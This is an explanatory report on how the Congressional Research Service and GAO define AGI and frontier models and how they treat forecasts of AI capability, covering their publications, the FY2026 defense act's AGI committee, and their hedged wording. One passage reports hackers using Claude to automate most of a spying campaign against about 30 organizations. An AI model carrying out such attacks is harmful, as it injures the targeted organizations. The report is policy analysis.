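# How the Congressional Research Service and the GAO Handle Forecasts of AI Capability

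## What do CRS and GAO produce for Congress, and which of it concerns generative AI?

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are nonpartisan agencies of the US legislative branch. CRS, part of the Library of Congress, writes policy and legal analysis for members and committees. GAO audits federal programs and assesses technologies. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in fiscal 1996, and members now turn mainly to CRS and GAO for neutral accounts of new technologies.

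CRS and GAO have both published on generative AI since 2023. Generative AI models are trained on large amounts of data and produce new text, images, code or other content. A member of Congress drafting a bill on generative AI needs to know what it does today and has to guess what it will do once the law is in force. A capability forecast is a claim about what AI will be able to do in the future, with or without a date or probability. How much a CRS or GAO author can say about future capabilities depends a good deal on who requested the work, what evidence is available and how many pages the format allows.

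### Requests, evidence and review

By law, CRS works only for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *About Site & FAQs* describes the agency as "shared staff" to committees and members of both parties. Members may consult it in confidence. It dates from 1914 and has about 600 employees, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Research Service*. Its then director, Newlen (2024), told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Robert Randolph Newlen* that CRS answered over 57,000 requests from congressional offices in fiscal 2023. CRS also starts research on its own to anticipate issues that Congress will care about.

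CRS answers many requests by telephone, in briefings or in confidential memoranda, so its published products are only part of what it tells Congress about AI. Some of the memoranda may well be about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

CRS has little power to compel evidence. The statute requires a federal agency to hand over records only when a congressional committee has authorized the request and CRS is acting as that committee's agent, which excludes most work for individual members and all research CRS initiates itself. Newlen said CRS usually gets what it needs through agreements and friendly contacts, but some agencies have told it to file Freedom of Information Act requests, and it had been trying to obtain two data resources since 2017. Newlen was asking Congress for broader authority,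 but only over federal agencies. CRS analysts would still have no right to see AI companies' internal test results, which are some of the best evidence about future AI capability.

GAO is larger than CRS. In fiscal 2025 it issued 671 products, made 1,833 new recommendations and did work for 90% of the full committees of Congress, by its own count. Its science team, called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, was set up in January 2019 and grew from 49 people that year to 166 at the end of fiscal 2024, according to *Science and Technology* (2025), GAO's account of its technical work for Congress. Most of GAO's audits respond to a congressional request or a mandate in law, and GAO gives those priority over work it starts itself. It has more freedom with technology assessments, which the science team often starts on its own initiative to serve several committees at once, as it did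 with quantum computing in 2021 and fusion energy in 2023. GAO can therefore study future AI capability without being asked, although requested work would come first.

GAO also describes its review process more fully than CRS does. Staff check the facts in each technology assessment and test the draft against GAO's standards. Then the relevant federal agencies read it, along with outside experts whom GAO picks to balance industry, academia, government and nongovernmental organizations. The Polaris Council, a standing panel of 23 senior outsiders, also advises the science team. Any statement about the future of AI has to satisfy all these readers, which probably favors cautious wording. CRS's previous director, Mazanec (2023), told Congress in *Majority Questions for the Record* that CRS also has a review and approval workflow and that its Office of Publishing oversees editing and quality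 assurance. But neither the FAQ nor the CRS overview page on the Library's website lists the steps.

CRS and GAO differ most clearly in what they may recommend. GAO tells federal agencies what to fix. Its science team made 210 recommendations in audits between 2019 and early 2025; agencies agreed with 194 and had carried out 94. In a technology assessment, GAO usually offers "policy options" instead and identifies who could act on each one. Its 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine included 11. CRS analyzes the effects of policy alternatives but by long custom does not recommend any of them. Neither practice rules out forecasting, since saying that AI will probably write reliable software by some date is not a recommendation.

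### The formats

CRS has moved toward short products over the past decade or so. It launched the Legal Sidebar in 2012, and the Insight and the In Focus in 2014, because congressional clients wanted less to read. In *Innovations in Support and Products*, Taylor (2023) presented CRS's guidance to authors, which sets an In Focus at two pages in two columns and an Insight or a Legal Sidebar at 1,000 words or less. Taylor's slides give no production times. In 2022 CRS produced 279 new reports, 282 new In Focus papers and 431 new Insights and Legal Sidebars, so most of these products were short. Authors and their managers choose the format case by case, and Mazanec said CRS has no single formal process for deciding which topic gets which product.

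| Product | Length | Typical evidence | Production time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS report | A few pages to over 100; "In Brief" reports, 12 or fewer | Laws, agency documents, published research and data | Varies |
| CRS In Focus | 2 pages | The same, much condensed | Varies |
| CRS Insight | Up to 1,000 words | Recent events and documents | Quick, for fast-moving issues |
| CRS Legal Sidebar | Up to 1,000 words | Statutes, court cases, regulations | Quick |
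| GAO technology assessment | In-depth; some recent ones are more concise | Research literature, interviews, outside experts | Varies; faster for the concise ones |
| GAO question-and-answer report | Between a Spotlight and a full assessment | Much as for an assessment | Medium-term |
| GAO Science & Tech Spotlight | 2 pages | Published studies, examples of current use | About 3 months |
| GAO horizon report | A few technologies in one report | Continuous monitoring by GAO scientists and analysts | Periodic; the first came out in November 2024 |
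| GAO audit | Varies | Agency records, interviews with officials, sometimes GAO's own tests | Varies; 3 and under 9 months in two quick cases |

The short formats leave little room for a forecast. To report an expert survey properly, an author has to give its date, sample, question wording and spread of answers, which could take up a tenth of a 1,000-word Insight. CRS products also "are not designed to provide comprehensive coverage of the academic literature," according to the Congressional Research Service FAQ, so an analyst can leave out a well-known survey of AI researchers without breaking CRS's rules.

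GAO's Spotlights have a fixed layout. The 2023 *Science & Tech Spotlight* on generative AI, for example, explains what the technology is, how it works, and how mature it is, then lists opportunities and challenges, and closes with questions for policymakers. Maturity here means the present state of the technology. The layout has no heading for future developments, though Spotlights do include possibilities under "opportunities." GAO's horizon report is the only format designed around the future, and it looks about ten years ahead. The first one covered gene editing, making semiconductor crystals in space, and biodegradable plastics. GAO said in 2025 that later ones "could focus on the long-term future of AI."

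CRS revises its products in place, which complicates any claim about what it has written. When an author changes any of the content, CRS marks the product "updated" and gives it a new version number but keeps the product number, so a citation to an In Focus by number alone could refer to several different texts. Products marked "archived" were current when published and have not been updated since. The public can compare versions because CRS's site provides every one published since 2018, according to the library catalog record for the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial intelligence*, a 2025 predecessor of the current AI index. The Library of Congress first opened CRS reports to the public in 2018 and added In Focus papers and Insights in March 2019 (Price 2019, *More Types of Congressional Research Service (CRS) Reports Added to Official Congress.gov*). The collection has been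 searchable within Congress.gov since March 2025 (Ferguson 2025, *Improved Public Access to CRS Reports on Congress.gov*).

### What CRS has written on AI

The best guide to CRS's output is its own index, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), numbered R48909 and updated on November 20, 2026. It has 75 entries: 27 In Focus papers, 19 reports, 13 videos (some also available as podcasts), 8 Legal Sidebars, 7 Insights and an infographic. CRS sorts them into twelve categories:

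- AI overview, covering technology and regulation: 13
- defense and national security: 12
- infrastructure, chiefly data centers: 10
- generative AI: 7
- economics and labor: 7
- biological sciences: 5
- finance: 5
- health care: 5
- facial recognition and biometrics: 4
- patents and intellectual property: 3
- elections: 2
- right of publicity, the right to stop others from using one's name or likeness commercially: 2

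The generative AI category understates how much CRS has written on the subject. Two of the products on labor also have generative AI in their titles, which brings the total across the index to eight. Many of the others, such as those on chatbot companions or on AI agents and cyberattacks, deal with systems built on generative models. The core document is the In Focus *Generative Artificial Intelligence: Overview, Issues, and Considerations for Congress* (IF12426), by Laurie Harris, who is credited on more of the general AI products than anyone else.

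No title in the index mentions AGI, superintelligence or timelines. The closest are an In Focus on an executive order, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (IF13268), a Legal Sidebar on AI safety collaboration and antitrust law (LSB11485), and an In Focus on the Chinese developer DeepSeek "and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence" (IF13051). This is weak evidence, because a report with a title about regulation can discuss AGI at length, and CRS describes the index as a selection that leaves out products with only a brief discussion of AI. Still, CRS has published several reports specifically on data centers and their electricity, water and permits. If it has published a product devoted to how capable AI will become, or when, that product is either missing from the index or listed under a title that doesn't make its subject clear.

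### What GAO has written on generative AI

GAO had issued over 60 reports and other publications on AI between 2018 and early 2025, many of them about particular uses such as facial recognition or automated trucking. The work on generative AI is a smaller and more orderly set. At its center are four linked reports, which started a year after the first Spotlight:

- June 2023: GAO's Spotlight *Generative AI* (GAO-23-106782), the two-page explainer that opened the series.
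- June 2024: *Generative AI Technologies and Their Commercial Applications* (GAO-24-106946), the first of the linked reports.
- September 2024: the Spotlight *Generative AI in Health Care* (GAO-24-107634).
- October 2024: *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (GAO-25-107651), the second linked report.
- April 2025: *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (GAO-25-107172), the third.
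- July 2025: *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (GAO-25-107653), the fourth.
- March 2026: a report on the ways AI can expose or misuse personal data, and on federal guidance about those risks.
- April 2026: *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO-26-107859), on how agencies buy AI.

GAO's labels for these publications overlap slightly. Its 2025 overview counts two technology assessments on generative AI in 2024 and, elsewhere in the document, two question-and-answer reports on the subject, which are almost certainly the same two publications. GAO has also published short papers on AI agents and on robotics, which are not part of the linked series.

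Over the three years, the reports' subject shifts from the technology to the government's handling of it. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fourth linked report, staff chose 12 agencies that had disclosed uses of generative AI, reviewed the inventories that 11 of them had filed, sorted the challenges that officials described, and interviewed White House policy staff. This method produces solid counts of what agencies had done by 2024 and records planned uses, but it was not designed to forecast what the models would be able to do in 2027. The 2026 reports continue in this direction. The privacy report drew on a panel of experts to list risks and ended with two recommendations to the Office of Management and Budget, according to HSToday's *GAO*, a trade-press summary. The Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn’t Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence*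 (2026) dates that report to March. The title of the April report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), includes the advice that agencies should "Collect and Apply Lessons Learned."

### Where a capability forecast can come from

An analyst at either agency who wants to tell Congress what AI will be able to do can draw on roughly three kinds of sources. The example for each is invented.

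A model or trend projection extends measurements into the future. An example is "If the length of task that AI completes keeps doubling every six months, AI will finish month-long projects by 2030." Readers can check the data and dispute the assumption that the doubling will continue. However, the trend may change, or the thing measured, such as scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), may be a poor measure of useful work.

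A survey of experts collects many judgments and reports the spread. It might find, for example, that half of 500 AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task by 2045. Surveys show how much informed people disagree, which a single projection can hide. But the answers can change a lot depending on how the question is worded, people who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting it, and in a fast-moving field a survey is out of date within a year or two.

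An executive statement is a public prediction by the leader of a company that builds AI. For example, a chief executive might tell investors that the company's systems will match Nobel laureates within two years. The speaker may have seen unreleased models that outside researchers have not, but also gains if investors, customers or legislators believe the prediction, and seldom publishes a method that a CRS analyst could examine.

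Two kinds of statement are borderline cases of a capability forecast. Projections of jobs lost to AI or electricity used by data centers are about effects, but they normally rest on some assumption about capability. Both agencies also often write that AI "could" do something, as when GAO wrote in 2023 that generative AI could help automate administrative tasks. Such statements describe a possibility without giving a date or probability, so nobody could later show they were wrong.

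## How do the two agencies define general-purpose AI, frontier models and AGI?

No one can check a prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030 unless someone has defined AGI. CRS and GAO both define today's AI systems in terms that a bill drafter could use, but they do less well with AGI. Two of GAO's main papers, on generative AI in 2024 and on AI agents in 2025, don't mention it. CRS defines it in work on defense and cyberattacks, but its definitions don't match one another, and one of them arguably describes systems that companies already sell.

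### Terms for systems that already exist

The first version of the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (IF12426, June 9, 2023) treats "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model" as two names for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Its example is the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns from text and generates more of it. Many other AI systems serve only the purpose their developers trained them for. This version of the paper doesn't mention AGI.

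By April 2025 CRS had narrowed the term slightly. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Taxonomy* (Harris, Wells and Madrid 2025), CRS's infographic of AI terms (IG10077), describes general-purpose models as a kind of generative AI. A broadly trained model that only sorted images would qualify under the 2023 wording if people could adapt it to enough tasks, but not under the 2025 wording, because it doesn't generate content. The infographic defines eight terms, including expert systems and deep learning, but not frontier models, agents or AGI. Harris and colleagues warn that the definitions "are evolving and still under debate."

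GAO's definition of a foundation model is nearly the same as CRS's 2023 definition. GAO's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-24-106946, June 2024) adds a narrower category, frontier models, which are the foundation models furthest ahead in new or powerful capabilities. GAO says they may also carry greater risks than other foundation models, and mentions fact checking and awareness of context.

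That definition depends on what else is on the market. It sets no threshold of computing power or test score, so a model can stop being a frontier model when a competitor releases a better one. GAO's report lists 25 models from seven developers as of April 2024 and shows which kinds of input and output each could handle, but doesn't say which were frontier models. The definition is adequate for a two-line explanation, but a law that put duties on frontier models would need a more precise one. Executive Order 14409 leaves its own term, "covered frontier model," undefined.

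GAO's *AI Agents* (GAO-25-108519), a Spotlight published in September 2025, states that there is "no universally agreed upon definition" of an AI agent and instead lists properties that make a system more agentic. It describes agents as systems that collect data from their surroundings, process it and then act, and that can make and adjust plans when the user hasn't spelled out the steps. Examples include self-driving cars and customer service software that processes a return instead of only answering a question about it.

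The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (IF13151, updated February 3, 2026) uses a definition from IBM: agentic AI "can accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision." The definition is usable, but "limited" could mean anything from hourly check-ins to no supervision at all.

An AI agent need not be general-purpose. GAO's example of a self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. A chatbot that can only answer questions, but on any subject, is general-purpose and not much of an agent. GAO said in 2025 that current agents were limited to specific purposes and that developers were working on broader ones, which is about as close as the Spotlight comes to discussing AGI.

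### General AI before ChatGPT

In its older overviews, CRS called AGI "general AI" and told Congress roughly how far away CRS thought it was. *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), version 3 of IF10608, described existing AI as "narrow," meaning tailored to particular tasks. It said that general or "strong" AI would show intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks, and that this was "unlikely to occur for decades, according to most analysts."

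In May 2021 the Congressional Research Service published a much longer overview, *Artificial Intelligence: Background, Selected Issues, and Policy Considerations* (R46795), also by Harris. It defined general AI in almost the same way but gave a shorter timeline, reporting that most analysts thought general AI "unlikely to occur for a decade or longer."

Both sentences are forecasts of AI capability. Taken literally, the 2017 sentence puts general AI no earlier than about 2037 and the 2021 sentence no earlier than 2031, so the earliest likely date moved up by six years in less than four years. Neither sentence names an analyst or cites a survey, so a congressional reader couldn't tell whether the analysts had changed their minds or Harris had consulted different ones.

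The 2021 report also described a disagreement among researchers. Some expected general AI to emerge from steady refinement of existing machine learning tools, and others thought it would take a new breakthrough. This matters for forecasting because people who expect steady refinement can extend current trends, while those who think a breakthrough is needed have to guess when it will happen.

In its national security work, CRS had the more basic problem of defining AI itself. Congress had told the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 13, 2019, but the deadline passed without one. CRS concluded in that year's update of its report on AI and national security (R45178) that "no official U.S. government definition of AI yet exists" (quoted in Aftergood, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS*).

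GAO ran into the same difficulty in its early work on AI. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, convened a forum on AI with participants from academia, business, government and nonprofit organizations. GAO published an account of it in March 2018 as a technology assessment (GAO-18-142SP). GAO's testimony about the forum that June (GAO-18-644T) included the heading "Several Definitions and Taxonomies of AI Exist." In 2025, GAO made much the same point about a newer term, agents.

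### What CRS kept and what it dropped

Harris's next overview, *Artificial Intelligence: Overview, Recent Advances, and Considerations for the 118th Congress* (R47644), omits the forecast. The Congressional Research Service published the report in August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT. The background section reuses a good deal of the 2021 text, including a discussion of whether software that automates repetitive office work counts as AI. It leaves out the passage on narrow and general AI that came immediately before that discussion in 2021, and the report's summary introduces "general-purpose AI" instead.

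Removing the old passage left the background section with no view on when general AI might come. The passage had probably become awkward, because it was hard to keep calling all existing AI narrow when one chatbot could write essays, translate and produce computer code. The estimate of "a decade or longer" may also have looked doubtful by then. But Harris could have updated it, or reported that analysts now disagreed more.

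The "Defining AI" section of the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (R48555, June 4, 2025) quotes the definition of AI in a 2020 statute and a newer one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which revised its wording in March 2024 partly in response to general-purpose and generative AI. The section doesn't divide AI into narrow and general or define AGI. It does keep one piece of the 2021 report almost word for word, the advice that a legal definition of AI should be broad enough to last as the technology changes and narrow enough to show whom the law covers.

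CRS's defense products kept the older terms. Sayler (2024), in *Emerging Military Technologies* (R46458, version of February 22, 2024), sorts AI into three categories. Narrow AI performs only the task it was trained for. General AI would perform a broad range of tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. Quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Sayler defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains." Sayler offers only a brief forecast, which is that general AI and superintelligence "do not yet—and may never—exist."

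"May never" is true of almost anything that hasn't been built, and unlike the 2021 estimate, it can't be checked. A footnote cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the range of expert opinion about general AI, but that book came out in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, and was ten years old by February 2024.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (IF11105, version 12, November 4, 2024), a two-page summary of the same subject by the same analyst, repeats the three categories and the "may never" sentence. CRS updated the primer again in January 2026. Army Recognition's *U.S. Congress Signals Where the Next U.S. Wars Will Be Won* (2026), a trade-press account, reported that the new version still separated narrow AI from "hypothetical AGI and superintelligence." It didn't quote the "may never" sentence, so it's unclear whether the new version keeps it.

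In both the report and the 2024 primer, Sayler says that policymakers generally use "AI" to mean "a computer system capable of human-level cognition," which would exclude every narrow system she goes on to describe. According to Chomsky, in *Congressional Research Service reviews emerging defence technologies and implications for US security*, that wording was still in the primer after the 2026 update. Sayler also says in both that the US government has no official definition of AI, although R46795 quotes a definition from a 2020 statute and attributes an earlier one to the fiscal 2019 defense act. Both claims can be true if "official" means a single definition for the whole government, but Sayler doesn't say so.

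The February 2026 paper on agents makes this more confusing. In a parenthesis, the Congressional Research Service defines AGI as "a theoretical form of AI that would be capable of human-level cognition," though another CRS product uses "human-level cognition" to describe all AI. A staff member who read both might reasonably wonder whether AI and AGI differ.

### AGI in the fiscal 2026 defense act

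The agents paper needed to define AGI because Congress had just ordered a study of it without defining the term. The study began as a separate Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced on July 31. The bill would have set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. It defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks," and distinguished them from narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

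Congress enacted a version of this in December 2025 as section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), renames the body and leaves out the definition. Kraus (2026) notes the omission in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* and adds that an earlier version of the defense act had the same wording as the Rounds bill. The section defines "innovation ecosystem" and takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the fiscal 2019 defense act. That definition covers systems that think or act like humans, or think or act rationally, and does not distinguish general AI from other kinds.

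The committee's duties still mention AGI several times. Its members, who include the deputy secretary of defense and the second-ranking officers of the services, must:

- write a policy for AI more advanced than any now existing, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence"
- analyze the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons
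- assess whether US adversaries are pursuing AGI, and how the United States could defend against its use

The final text calls for a forecast more directly than the Rounds bill, which covered only the "current trajectory" of the technology. In other places it requires less. The bill required a strategy for adopting AGI, but the act requires one for "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence," which it doesn't define either. By CRS's definition, general-purpose AI already exists, so the strategy could be mostly about current products rather than a future technology. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part.

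Others who described the provision emphasized AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) named it in the headline, and the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* said the required policy would cover advanced systems "including artificial general intelligence."

CRS's guide to the act does not mention it. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (IF13197, version 1, April 7, 2026) gives section 1535 one sentence, on the committee's duties, which are to shape the Pentagon's strategy for advanced AI, study related technologies and work out what resources those technologies need. The paper came out six days after the deadline for setting up the committee, but doesn't mention the deadline or whether the Pentagon met it.

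CRS's paper on the act does not mention that Congress ordered a study of AGI, partly because it covers 34 sections in two pages. But Theohary and Sayler, who wrote it, found room to explain "technical debt," a software term in section 1503, and Sayler had been defining general AI for Congress since at least 2024. CRS's paper on AI agents and cyberattacks, published two months earlier, had quoted the mandate for the AGI study at length.

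### The US-China Commission's higher bar

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, had already given Congress a very different definition of AGI in its annual report, published on November 19, 2024. Burgan reported in the trade publication MeriTalk that the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task."

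On that basis, the Commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted the executive branch to have authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give AI development its highest priority rating, known as DX. None of the CRS definitions would support such a dramatic proposal, because a crash program makes some sense for a machine that surpasses the best experts at every intellectual task, but much less for one that can handle a broad range of tasks.

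The Commission's definition of AGI is closer to what Sayler's 2024 report calls superintelligence. CRS's own definitions of superintelligence also differ. Sayler's report defines it as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. The primer, published nine months later, defines it as AI that could exceed human-level cognition "across most tasks," which is close to what the Rounds bill calls AGI. A forecast of superintelligence in the primer's sense could therefore come true well before AGI in the Commission's sense.

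### One system, several answers

Anthropic's AI model Claude is a good test of these definitions because CRS has described a real use of it. The agents paper describes a September 2025 spying campaign in which hackers used Claude against around 30 organizations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude reportedly automated 80% to 90% of the campaign, while people chose the targets and approved the removal of data. Some researchers questioned how autonomous or successful the campaign was.

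| Source and date | Term | What a system must do | Does Claude meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, IF12426, June 2023 | General-purpose AI | Adapt to many tasks after training on broad data | Yes |
| GAO, GAO-24-106946, June 2024 | Frontier model | Be one of the most advanced foundation models | The newest versions do; older ones no longer do |
| Congressional Research Service, IF13151, February 2026, quoting IBM | Agentic AI | Reach a specific goal with limited supervision | Yes, when connected to software tools |
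| Sayler, R46458, February 2024 | General AI | Perform a broad range of tasks, some without specific training | Arguably yes |
| Congressional Research Service, IF13151, February 2026 | AGI | Be capable of human-level cognition | Unclear, since the paper gives no test |
| U.S. Congress, S. 2604, July 2025 | AGI | Have the potential to match or exceed people on most cognitive tasks | Depends on the list of tasks |
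| Burgan, on the Commission's report, November 2024 | AGI | Equal or beat people in every cognitive domain | No |

Sayler wrote for CRS in February 2024 that general AI didn't exist, but CRS had already described a model that arguably fit Sayler's definition. IF12426, published eight months earlier, said that GPT-3, a 2020 model, could translate English into French with few or no training examples, and did it better than earlier models explicitly trained to translate. Translation looks like a task "for which they were not specifically trained," in Sayler's words, and GPT-3 and its successors could do many others.

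Sayler could reasonably reply that GPT-3's training text contained plenty of French, or that "a broad range" means something closer to everything a person can do. But the second reply adds a comparison with people that isn't in the written definition of general AI. Without that comparison, general AI probably already existed when Sayler wrote that it might never exist.

The Rounds definition is better because it compares AI with people, but whoever applies it has to decide which tasks count as cognitive, how to weigh them, and whether the human standard is an average adult or a trained professional. Claude could beat an average adult at most written tasks and still fail to do a professional's job reliably from start to finish. The word "potential" loosens the test further, since it could cover a system that hasn't yet matched anyone but that people expect to improve.

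Under the Commission's definition, an AI system is not AGI if the best people still outperform it in even one domain. AI could take over most office work and design new weapons without meeting that definition, so the statement that AGI has not arrived is a poor guide to how capable AI has become.

The arrival of AGI could therefore mean something that happened around 2020, something that depends on a choice of tasks, or something that may come long after AI has changed the economy. The dates in expert surveys also shift with the definition in the question. The Pentagon's committee will have to choose a definition, or avoid relying on one, before it reports in January 2027. The report would be about a system that nobody has built if the committee used the Commission's definition, but much of it could be about products like those on GenAI.mil if it used Sayler's. Kraus notes that the Pentagon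 launched that platform in December 2025 with generative AI from Google and xAI.

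## What do CRS reports say about future AI capability?

Seven CRS products since 2023 bear most directly on what AI can do: an overview of generative AI, a general report on AI, a report on regulation, and In Focus papers on DeepSeek, AI agents, biosecurity and a 2026 executive order. None gives a date or a probability for any future AI capability. CRS analysts describe present abilities in some detail, often from the developers' own accounts, but they usually address future abilities by posing questions for Congress.

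CRS's wording is a rough guide to how confident it is in a claim about AI. It tends to write "can" for something AI does now, "could," "may" or "might" for a possibility, and "reportedly" for a claim it hasn't confirmed. It writes that AI "will" do something only when reporting someone else's view or asking a question. For example, the August 2023 report quotes the Department of Education's statement that AI "will have powerful impacts on learning." But CRS sometimes writes "could" about things that have already happened, so its wording isn't a reliable guide.

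### Hidden abilities and small gains in 2023

Laurie Harris wrote the first version of the Congressional Research Service's generative AI overview (IF12426, June 9, 2023) three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. She attributes "drastically improved capabilities" to the growth of models from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. As evidence, she cites GPT-3's skill at translation and GPT-4's better performance than earlier models on simulated graduate and professional exams. For the technology's limits, she relies on OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 "is not fully reliable."

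The paper has one idea about what larger models might do, which Harris calls "capability overhang." She defines it as hidden abilities that appear as models get bigger and surprise both their makers and their users. Eight weeks later, in her general CRS report on AI (R47644, August 4, 2023), she explained the phrase differently, as hidden capabilities that researchers "have not uncovered or thought to test for yet."

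The two definitions differ on why an AI ability can come as a surprise. If a chatbot turns out to be able to plan a cyberattack, then under the June definition it can do so because the company built a bigger model, while under the August definition it may have had the ability since its release without anyone having tried it.

Testing each new model before release is reasonably good at finding abilities that models gain as they get larger. It is less likely to find abilities that nobody has thought to look for, so a bill on testing would also have to make developers keep testing models that people already use.

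AI will probably do things that nobody predicted, which is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts, but Harris doesn't draw that conclusion. Each product mentions capability overhang in one sentence and doesn't return to it in the closing questions.

Unlike the June paper, R47644 includes a general measure of progress. Harris takes it from the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics overseen by a committee at Stanford University. The index covers research activity, benchmark scores, hiring, business adoption and policy. Harris quotes the 2023 edition, which found that AI kept setting records but that "year-over-year improvement on many benchmarks continues to be marginal." She also reports the index's more optimistic finding that AI had begun to speed up science, with examples from hydrogen fusion and antibody design.

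Small gains on a benchmark can mean that AI progress is slowing or that models are already close to the top score. A model that goes from 95% to 97% gains only two points but makes 40% fewer mistakes, and it can gain at most three more points however good it becomes. Harris doesn't say which explanation applied, and a congressional reader could easily take "marginal" to mean that AI was slowing down.

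The timing was also unlucky, because the 2023 index mostly describes 2022, before GPT-4 came out, and R47644 doesn't mention GPT-4. A staff member who read both products that summer would have read in June that capabilities had "drastically improved" and in August that yearly gains were marginal. Both statements can be true, since the June paper compares generations of models and the index compares test scores one year apart, but Harris doesn't reconcile them.

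Harris is more careful to distinguish what AI can do from what people use it for. On health care, she cites a 2022 GAO report about machine learning tools for diagnosing selected diseases, including some cancers, heart disease and Alzheimer's. Medical providers had generally not adopted the tools widely. Harris adds that stakeholders had remarked on the slow progress, and she lists doubts about accuracy, privacy and legal liability. A forecast of what AI can do in medicine would therefore not be enough to predict when patients will notice a difference.

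R47644 doesn't mention the two best-known warnings about future AI from spring 2023. In March, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

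The report was finished late enough to include them, since it covers the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House on July 21, two weeks before publication. Harris also included a March 2023 report by the US Chamber of Commerce and the accusation that large technology companies were putting speed ahead of safety.

The closest thing to a warning of catastrophe is testimony from Jason Matheny, then head of the research organization RAND. He told a Senate committee in March 2023 that the United States was unprepared for AI's security challenges, and mentioned new cyber weapons, mass disinformation and the design of advanced biological weapons. Harris quotes the testimony in a section on national security, after a list of Pentagon strategies and budgets.

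The only trend that Harris herself projects in R47644 is interest in AI, which, she writes, "shows no signs of slowing in the near future."

### The overview two years later

By April 2025 Harris had rewritten much of the generative AI overview. Version 5 of IF12426, which the Congressional Research Service updated on April 2, 2025, has a new section headed "Capabilities and Advances." CRS may have revised the text again since, but the Congressional Research Service's index of AI products still lists the paper under the 2025 title. Several changes affect what it tells Congress about capability:

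- "Capability overhang" became "emergent abilities," with nearly the same definition as in June 2023.
- "Drastically improved capabilities" became "improved capabilities."
- Harris dropped GPT-3's translations and GPT-4's exam scores as evidence, and cited the 2024 AI Index.
- She added models that handle text, images, audio and video together.
- She added reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.
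- The estimated cost of training a model went from over $4.6 million, for GPT-3, to "millions to tens of millions of dollars."

The new name for capability overhang is better, because Harris's June 2023 definition really described abilities that emerge as models get larger. But the overview still lacks her August 2023 idea that existing models may have abilities nobody has found. That idea had held up rather well. Before companies trained models specifically to reason, researchers had already gotten better answers from existing models by asking them to write out their steps.

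The 2024 AI Index helps explain the "marginal" gains of the year before. According to the passage Harris quotes, language models had "surpassed human performance on traditional English-language benchmarks," and researchers needed more comprehensive tests. So the gains were small at least partly because the old tests had become too easy. Harris doesn't refer back to the 2023 finding, so someone who reads only one of the two products could conclude either that models had barely improved or that they had surpassed people on the old tests, depending on which one they read.

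She quotes OpenAI's description of reasoning models as systems that "try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes," and adds that they "still frequently make mistakes." She names OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The newest of these came out in February 2025, so a staff member who followed CRS's index to the overview in November 2026 would have found an account of capability more than a year and a half old. The OpenAI warning about GPT-4's reliability was already in the 2023 version.

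The rewritten overview still contains no forecast. The closest it comes is the phrase "As GenAI development continues and its use grows," which Harris uses to introduce the closing list of what Congress might consider.

### Catastrophic risk and the AI race

Harris's report on regulation (R48555, June 4, 2025) is the longest of the seven products, and the one where a discussion of catastrophic risk would fit best. Harris uses the word "existential" once there, quoting a September 2024 study by Florence G'sell at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. G'sell argued that governments can't wait for complete information, because by then it may be too late to prevent "existential or unacceptable risk." Harris presents this as a view of the debate and doesn't assess it.

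She is much more direct about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human goals and values. She writes that the technical challenges "remain" and that researchers are still working on solutions that are reliable and work at scale. She doesn't attribute this to "some researchers" or soften it with "may," although her footnote cites a World Economic Forum article rather than technical research. But she doesn't say whether the problem gets harder as systems become more capable, which would matter most to a reader thinking about future AI.

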